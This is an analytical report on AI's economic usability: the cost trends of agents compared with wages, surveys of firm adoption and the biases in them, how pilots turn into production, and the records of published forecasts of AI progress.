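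The cost of running the best model can rise even as the price per token falls. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the new record takes 50 times as many tokens, the run costs five times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the run constant, about half of the progress over time on the science questions disappears. The cheaper test results reported for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that frontier costs don't always rise.

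Buyers of finished work need to know the price per completed task, but the evidence on that price is the weakest. Zhu's first version reported a result for it, but the November 2026 version withdraws that result because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu also summarises a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, which an ordinary customer may not find. Epoch AI used the 13-fold figure in a September headline about AI getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

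### An agent's hourly rate

The most useful comparison for an employer is between an agent's cost and a person's wages. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks what it costs to achieve METR's time horizons. He divides the cost of an agent's attempt by the time the task would take a person. If an attempt costs $50 and the task would take a person two hours, the agent's hourly rate is $25.

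An agent's hourly cost rises steeply as it approaches its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. Since half of those attempts fail, the cost per correct result is twice as high, or about $700 for each hour of human work replaced. An employer who could hire a software engineer for less would have no reason to use o3 on tasks that long.

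Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees that costs are becoming a barrier. It estimates that current frontier models attempt tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage hasn't risen as models have improved. On this view, bills are larger because the tasks are longer. The two estimates may cover different models. They may also reflect different points on the cost curve, since GPT-5's rate rose ninefold between 45 minutes and two hours.

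If Redwood is right, computing costs hardly affect whether delegating a task to an AI saves money. For a task that would cost $100 to have a person do, an AI attempt would cost $3 and succeed half the time, so delegation would save money as long as a perfect check cost less than $47. If Ord's figure for o3 is typical of agents at their limit, delegation wouldn't save money even if checking were free.

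Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* supports part of Ord's argument. Harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes them possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But the paper also notes that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. An agent's hourly rate could therefore stay high for tasks at its own horizon, even as tasks at last year's horizon become cheap.

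### What a year of cheaper models would change

The choice of price trend makes a large difference to forecasts of expensive agent work. Suppose Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index stays at 15.8%, the work takes the same number of tokens, and checking still costs $50 per accepted project. Starting from the maximum cost in July 2026, these are the costs a year later:

| Assumed price trend | AI cost per accepted project | With checking |
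|---|---|---|
| No change | $950 | $1,000 |
| 40% fall (Zhu) | $570 | $620 |
| 5-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | $190 | $240 |
| 10-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | $95 | $145 |

Under Zhu's trend, the agent would still cost slightly more than the average freelancer, while under the others it would cost less than half as much. None of these trends comes from freelance projects, so a forecast would have to include the whole range.

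The same price trends matter much less where checking and errors make up most of the cost. In the $100 task, where a missed error costs $2,000, cutting the agent's price from $10 to $1 lowers the required success rate only from 76% to 73%. Halving the share of errors that the check misses would lower it to 64%. A forecaster should therefore apply the price trend to c alone, and needs separate evidence before assuming that checking will get cheaper or better.

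## Company use: from pilot to profit

A firm can work out that an agent would save it money and still not use one. Surveys measure how many companies have started using AI, how many have spread it through the business, and how many think it has raised their profits. In autumn 2026, about a quarter of US firms used AI. In a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey a few months earlier, 40% of respondents at large companies said they were scaling up AI agents, and 37% of all respondents reported some effect on profit. These percentages describe different groups of firms, and none of them measures the share of firms that move from one stage to the next.

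### How many firms use AI

The best data come from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels. The Bureau surveys each panel once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% of businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026, but that was about 117,000 businesses.

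The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation by the consultancy Kent Applied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December to May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail.

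The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025, it asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", and then about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows how much this change affected the results for firms with 250 or more employees. About 12% of them said yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to have more than doubled in five months. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. This second change seems to have made little difference. The last result under the old wording was 24.6%, and the first two under the new one were 24.2% and 25.0%.

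Around the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI. That figure counts a bank and a five-person plumbing business equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a figure of 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. This is the share of employees who worked at firms that used AI, not the share who used it themselves. Most of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

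Other surveys give much higher figures for AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries.

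| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US employers | Any use by the firm in two weeks | November 2025 | 17% |
| Allen | US individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| The Tribune | Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Business uses AI | August 2026 | 86% |
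| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at all levels, worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | 89% |

The differences are too large for the survey dates alone to explain. Business owners who sign up for a training programme are probably keener on new tools than most, and people whose companies have no interest in AI have little reason to answer a long questionnaire about it. The Census series is the right starting point for a forecast about US firms in general. The Goldman Sachs survey also found that only 18% of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations, which is more useful than its adoption figure.

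### From using AI to profiting from it

McKinsey asked how far companies had got with AI agents. At companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the answers changed noticeably in a year:

| Use of agents at large companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up in at least one function | 27% | 40% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% |
| None | 30% | 27% |

The share of smaller companies scaling up agents rose only from 21% to 22%. The increase at large companies is probably real. Their 2026 figure comes from 595 respondents, so its margin of error is about four points either way, before allowing for the weighting by country.

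Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026 and found only 15% with scaled deployments. It included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, which should have made its figure higher than McKinsey's. But Deloitte's top category required several agents working together across many workflows, while McKinsey's required one business function. Another 43% of Deloitte's respondents were expanding agents across functions, which brings the total to 58%, compared with 70% of the large companies in McKinsey's survey that were at least piloting. The two results are much closer on this basis than the original 15% and 40%. Both consultancies sell advice on adopting AI and relied on managers' own accounts.

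Company use of AI has not led to widespread profit. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

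Profit may be flat because the deployments are too new to have paid back their setup costs. Running costs may also be absorbing some of the gain, since a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said such costs had limited their use of AI. Although 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, people's estimates of the time they save are unreliable, as the trial with software developers showed. Even a real saving may not raise profit if competitors save as much and prices fall. A flat profit figure is therefore weak evidence that usable capability has stopped growing.

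Firms have recently been good at predicting whether they will use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use it within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with that. According to a US government working paper reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Expectations were too high in 2023, when firms predicted growth of more than 25% and actual growth was 14%.

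Firms have been much worse at predicting AI's effects than their own adoption of it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Forecasters can largely rely on firms' plans to predict adoption over the next six months, but shouldn't rely on firms' expectations about jobs or profits.

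### Why a snapshot is not a pass rate

Among the large companies in McKinsey's survey that had at least started experimenting with agents, 55% (40 out of 73) were scaling them up. This figure doesn't measure the chance that an experiment leads to a scaled deployment, because some companies began years ago and others last month, and the recent ones have not had time to scale up.

Suppose the number of AI projects begun each year doubles annually, and every project reaches production after exactly two years. The total number ever begun also doubles each year, so only a quarter of today's total had begun by two years ago. A survey would therefore find 25% of projects in production, although all of them will eventually reach it.

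More generally, if a share s of projects eventually succeeds, each success takes d months, and the total number begun doubles every T months, then:

share in production = s × 2^(−d/T)

The bias disappears when projects finish quickly or when few new ones begin. This can make trends misleading, since the share in production can rise just because new projects make up less of the total. Suppose 1, 2, 4 and 8 projects begin in four successive years, and then 8 a year. If each takes two years to reach production, the share in production is 20% at the end of the fourth year, 30% a year later and 48% the year after that, even though neither the success rate nor the speed has changed.

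The rise from 27% to 40% in the share of large companies scaling AI could partly reflect the same ageing. In 2025, 43% of large companies were experimenting or piloting, and by 2026 far fewer were still experimenting. If no company dropped back and all the companies that started scaling came from that 43%, then 30% of that group moved up in a year (13 of 43 points). If companies making up 7 of the original 27 points dropped back, 20 points must have moved up to reach 40%, or 47% of the group. The published totals would be the same in both cases.

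Surveys of current users have the opposite bias, because they miss projects that ended. A company that tried agents and gave up before April 2026 couldn't take part in Deloitte's survey, so the 15% is a share of only the companies still using them. *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte's survey of 3,235 leaders in August and September 2025, measured the share of AI pilots that reached production, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Only a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, but each organisation's percentage mixed pilots of different ages.

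### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on pilots comes from a 2025 MIT study. According to *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), the study looked at roughly 300 deployments and found that about 95% of pilots had no measurable impact on profit and loss. Headlines turned this into a 95% failure rate.

A pilot can show that an AI system works without having a measurable effect on profit, because pilots are small by design. If ten employees at a company of 10,000 each save a tenth of their time, the company saves 0.01% of its working hours, which is too little to detect in its accounts.

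Five per cent of 300 is 15 deployments, which would give a 95% interval of about 3% to 8% if they were a random sample. This sampling error matters little compared with how the researchers chose the deployments. A sample of publicised projects, for example, would not represent the ones companies keep private.

Timing could account for a great deal. Companies were starting AI projects at a fast-growing rate in 2025, and a profit has to wait until a project is in production. The formula above shows what eventual success rate would produce a 5% share at different speeds:

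| Number of projects doubles every | Time from start to profit | Share showing a profit if all succeed | Eventual success rate implied by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 50% | 10% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 25% | 20% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 12.5% | 40% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 6.25% | 80% |

Nobody has measured the values in the first two columns well enough to choose a row. A 5% share is compatible with most projects failing or with most succeeding later.

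McKinsey found that 37% of respondents saw some effect on profit. That figure is a share of organisations, while the 95% is a share of pilots, so they could both be right. If each pilot independently had a 5% chance of success, a company with nine pilots would have a 37% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁹). This calculation is only an illustration, since McKinsey's respondents could also credit AI that had never been part of a pilot.

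Ali and colleagues, who work at Citigroup, Ernst & Young and Nvidia, think that much of the gap between capable models and business results is a measurement problem. Their own trial at a global bank has this problem. When analysts rewrote procedures, the time they spent refining each document fell from 27.4 hours to 2.9, a saving of 89%. But the 27.4 hours was an estimate, and their own standard for claiming value requires timings of matched tasks done without AI. Many pilots probably lack that baseline, so they could save a lot of time and still count among the 95%.

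They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by 2027. Cancellation is closer than the earlier measure to what most people mean by failure, and the forecast rate is less than half as high.

### Following projects from the start

A cohort study avoids these problems by listing projects when they begin and following all of them, including the ones that end. Here is an invented company with 100 AI projects:

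| Begun | Projects | In production | Cancelled | Still a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| In the past year | 80 | 4 | 6 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 12 | 74 |

In a snapshot of the company's projects, 14% are in production. The other 86% have not all failed, since the company has cancelled only 12 projects. Half of the older projects reached production within two years, and a forecaster needs this figure as the pass rate for the stage.

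For each project, such a study would record:

- the start date, the task, and what the task cost before AI
- the model, harness and budget, with the date of every change
- the date the project entered or left each stage, and why it stopped
- how many results people check and how many they reject
- total cost and time saved, measured 6, 12 and 24 months after the start

Projects still running at the end of the study count as unfinished instead of failed, just as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. For each month, the researcher divides the number of projects that reached production by the number in progress at the start of that month, then combines the monthly rates into a curve.

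A two-year pass rate is slow to reflect new models, since a rate published in 2026 describes projects that began with the models of 2024. Comparing cohorts at the same age gives an earlier indication. If 15% of the 2025 projects were in production after six months, compared with 5% of the 2024 projects at that age, the newer group would probably have a higher two-year rate too.

Some of the data needed to track pilots over time already exist. In McKinsey's survey, 552 people answered in both 2025 and 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues used them only to check that their results matched the full sample's, but a table of their answers in each year would show how many pilots had grown and how many had disappeared. The U.S. Census Bureau could follow firms for less time, because it draws a new sample every year and then leaves those businesses out for at least a year (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey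 Methodology V6*). A firm's few answers could show whether it started or stopped using AI, but rarely whether a pilot turned a profit. Planned and actual adoption match only in total, so the firms that planned to use AI may not be the ones that did.

### What Claude's usage records show

Usage records are another source, and they don't depend on managers' memories. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work tasks in a US government database of occupations. Wan and colleagues report that only 17.2% of all tasks had enough use to appear in the January 2026 edition, which required at least 15 conversations or five separate accounts per task. The most frequent work activities were modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students.

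The threshold makes the 17.2% hard to compare over time, because a larger sample of conversations would push more tasks over it even if nobody changed how they worked. A task with 15 conversations may also be one that almost no one in the occupation gives to Claude.

The Index's success rates, such as the 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours, depend on which tasks customers bring. If customers learn what Claude does badly and stop asking for it, the measured success rate will rise without any improvement in the model. The rate can also fall while the model gets better, if customers start bringing harder tasks.

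The gap between theoretical and observed exposure in Anthropic's comparison tends to overstate AI's untapped potential. Theoretical exposure includes tasks that models do unreliably or at too high a cost. Observed exposure counts only Claude use, so if a law firm moved all its drafting from Claude to ChatGPT, observed exposure in legal work would fall even though the firm was using as much AI as before.

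Records from one company are good evidence that people find a task worth bringing to a model, and they show early which new kinds of task customers are trying. They can't show why a task is missing or what users did with the answer. For example, the record is much the same whether a lawyer pastes the model's contract clause into a document or deletes it.

In simulations by Wan and colleagues, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy and systems that only the employer can access, apart from limits such as physical work. No real workers gave these reasons, so they are hypotheses to test. An agent that the employer has connected to its records would avoid part of the problem.

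### Ten steps before a person steps in

Companies that put agents into production keep them under close control. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Pan and others, who surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge and said they deliberately limited agents' autonomy.

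Ten steps is therefore a design choice, and the agents may have been capable of more. The choice makes sense when errors accumulate. If each step had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, an agent would complete ten steps without a fatal error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. The number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of work, though, because one step might search a database while another runs a program that replaces a day of calculation.

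Ritchie and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, argue that these limits reflect real gaps in capability. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, and the best one, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Several weaker models got no search results and told the customer that the shop didn't sell those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the empty result as odd and searched another way. The agents had access to every system they needed, and no manager or regulator restricted them, so the failures came from the models themselves. But the study tested models from 2025, and the survey is just as old, so neither shows how many steps companies allow GPT-6.2 Astra.

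### The dispute over the gap

OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang", meaning that users have not yet caught up. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability research, attribute the gap more to unreliable systems and how slowly institutions change.

Part of the disagreement is about what "can do" means. If it refers to the models' best test runs, the gap includes tasks they often get wrong, and users are right not to give them those tasks. If it refers only to tasks that meet the definition of usable capability, unreliable tasks are already excluded, and the gap is work that firms could profitably hand over today. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the view that customers should use its products more.

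The explanations lead to different forecasts. An overhang could shrink quickly even if models stopped improving. If unreliability is the main obstacle, use will grow when better models arrive. If institutions are the obstacle, neither training courses nor better models will speed things up much, and firms will take years to rewrite their procedures. Some observations would help to tell them apart:

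| Observation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Use of the same model keeps rising as staff get training and access to company data | Overhang |
| Firms with years of experience still check as many results as they did at first | Unreliability |
| Firms raise step limits within months of getting a more reliable model | Unreliability |
| New firms use far more AI than old ones in the same industry, with the same models | Slow institutional change |

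The evidence is mixed. Large and small companies could buy the same models in 2026, but only the large ones made much progress in scaling up agents. Unreliable models alone can't explain that difference. It could come from slow change at small firms, or from setup costs that only a large firm can spread over enough work. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms and more productive firms used AI more, which fits the institutional explanation, although young firms may also do more of the work that AI is good at. The practitioners Pan and others studied had already got past the obstacles to deployment, but they still named reliability as their main problem.

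Surveys of managers don't settle whether the models or the companies using them are the main limit. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 72% blamed the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. The second answer combines unreliable agents with weak management. A better test would compare firms that keep the same model for a year while improving their data and training with firms that only upgrade the model. If only the first group hands over much more work to AI, the result would favor OpenAI's explanation.

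## Published forecasts and their ranges

Few published forecasts estimate what share of a system's capability will be economically usable. Most predict a related quantity, such as a benchmark score, the date of a milestone, a company's revenue or economic growth. Forecasters poll experts, start from a benchmark and add time for everything it leaves out, or extrapolate an economic measure. Anyone who needs the usable share has to estimate it from these forecasts, with a range that reflects how far past forecasts have missed.

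### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. One question was about the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

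| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and 84% of the way from the starting value to the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. Progress may slow after one unusually good model, but even at METR's slowest estimate of the doubling time, 196 days, the horizon would pass seven hours by the end of December.

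The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, but reaching 8 hours only in 2030 means doubling about every two and a half to three years after that. A forecaster who uses both medians therefore assumes a sharp slowdown after 2026 that perhaps nobody on the panel predicted, since the medians may come from different people.

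The survey's median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, provided that it arrives this century. Under the survey's definition, such a system can cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. A system could therefore qualify as artificial general intelligence and still cost too much to count as usable capability.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about something closer to usable capability. They described three scenarios for 2030 and told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered. These are the economists' average probabilities for each scenario and their median forecasts of the working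 hours in which people use generative AI:

| Scenario | What AI can do in software by 2030 | Probability | Hours assisted, 2030 | Hours assisted, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 8% | 25% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% | 13% | 45% |
| Rapid | Surpass all freelance engineers | 14% | 24% | 62% |
| No scenario assumed | | | 10% | 40% |

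In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030. The median economist still expects it to assist with less than a quarter of working hours that year, compared with an estimated share of a little over 3% in 2024, and AI may do very little in an assisted hour. Superforecasters expect less use than economists in the long run, with a median of 33% of working hours for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers.

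The median economist predicts that the US economy will grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, or by 3.3% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute about 84% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16% to disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability, and only 0.3% to disagreement about capability itself.

This result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly disagree about the AI and agree about the economics. However, the scenarios bundled software with robotics, so two people considering the same scenario may have imagined different machines, and some of the 16% may really be disagreement about capability. If the result holds, better benchmarks will narrow economic forecasts only a little, and data on how firms check, adopt and pay for AI should narrow them more.

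An individual expert's range is too narrow to represent expert opinion as a whole. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. If disagreement is half of the variance, the standard deviation for the whole group is about 1.4 times (√2) that of a typical member.

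### The record of past panels

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. On the four resolved questions about AI benchmarks, domain experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

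Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend. These results don't establish that a trend line is the best forecast for AI, because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules.

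Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
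| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two benchmarks. Revenue was the biggest surprise, at 1.9 times the forecast, and even people who expected very fast progress had underestimated it. An outdated starting point accounts for a factor of about 1.4, because the survey relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold instead of the 3.4-fold that the forecast implied, which accounts for another factor of 1.4.

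The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, that was five problems out of 15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%. Luck could explain some of the jump, but even the bottom of the interval is above the 2026 forecast.

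Most of these misses were underestimates, so a forecaster has reason to extend the top of a range further than the bottom. SWE-bench Verified is a reason not to add the same upward correction to every forecast.

### From a benchmark to a working programmer

A gap model starts with a benchmark that AI will soon master and adds time for each remaining difference from real work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid progress, used one to predict the arrival of a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, had two steps:

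1. Predict when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems.
2. Estimate how much longer it will take to get from that system to one that can handle real work at the company.

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives 1.5 as the score at which a model matches the best human. The best result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, on five of the seven problems, which was still some way from saturation by that standard.

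The second step is harder. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems give clear feedback and involve little parallel work. Real AI research, by contrast, involves millions of lines of code. The forecaster treats each such difference as a gap and estimates how much research it will take to close.

Suppose saturation is 12 months away and closing the gaps would then take 24 months of research at today's speed, putting the milestone 36 months away. If AI tools make research 1.5 times as fast after saturation, closing the gaps takes 16 months and the total falls to 28 months.

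Adding up the median time for each gap tends to give a date that is too early, because long delays add more time than short ones save. If two gaps each take 3, 6 or 12 months with equal probability, the median for each is 6 months, but the median for both together is 15 months, not 12. A simulation that draws a value for each gap avoids this mistake.

Forecasters who agree on the method can still differ by years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, endorsed the method because it uses data and lets a forecaster estimate each part separately, but its median was January 2032, or November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, who worked on the original forecast, recalls that the AI 2027 model's output was December 2028. His personal median was 2030 because he expected something to be missing from the model.

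*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people are bad at judging which skills a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The critic's objection applies to any forecast of usable capability; for example, a firm may find out only in a pilot that its price list contradicts its contracts.

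The starting benchmark may also add little information. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, since many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. Evidence that AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects would matter more to them. In an exchange with another critic, the AI 2027 forecasters accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the calculation.

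The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December 2025 and put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the example above, the same kind of assumption made a difference of eight months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His milestone was now the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A forecaster using these dates should allow for further revisions of this size.

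The AI Futures Project has also graded the predictions it made in AI 2027. It estimates that progress has gone at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 24 months after the start would take 32 months. The project calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

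AI 2027 was more accurate on some predictions than others, which a single percentage doesn't show. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider its section on coding automation in early 2026 accurate, but China does not seem to have consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted for mid-2026. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, so part of the measured shortfall comes from correcting the starting point. The updated grade, which the forecasters gave themselves, leaves out older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

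Technology readiness levels are an earlier staged method. NASA developed the scale to describe how close a technology is to use, from basic principles at level 1 to proven operation at level 9. In 2021, Martínez-Plumed and others adapted it to AI and added a second dimension for how general the technology is. A system built for one narrow task can be at level 9 while a general version of the same technology is still in the laboratory. A forecaster using their charts has to state the range of tasks for which a level has been reached, and that range serves much the same purpose as the denominator of a usable share. A level doesn't give the chance of reaching the next one, so a forecast also needs pass rates for each stage.

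### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project found time horizons a poor basis for predicting the Automated Coder because nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to it. The project now gives weight to two measures closer to economic use.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

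months to the milestone = D × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is uplift today, U\* is uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, in months. Kokotajlo's median values are U = 2, U\* = 20 and D = 5. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Assumption | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
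| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |

Today's uplift matters much more than the exact milestone, but nobody has measured it well. The uplift of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of METR's follow-up trial with developers, which METR considers biased downwards.

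The doubling time also comes partly from staff surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after an adjustment for an unusually strong model. Small errors in the estimates can change the doubling time a lot when uplift is near 1. If employees had overstated both figures by a fifth, the true rise would be from 1.04 to 3.33, which is nearly six doublings of uplift minus 1, compared with three and a half in the survey.

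A proper measure of uplift would include some of what benchmarks leave out, because the time engineers spend repairing AI-written code reduces how much they gain from using AI. But uplift covers only coding at AI companies.

The AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder milestone.

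Revenue is an attractive indicator because it reflects customers' decisions to pay, but it is price multiplied by quantity, so it can grow more slowly than use. If competition halves the price and use triples, revenue rises by only 50%. If a firm pays $10 for work that would have cost it $100, only the $10 counts as revenue. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post points out that rivals with similar models could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

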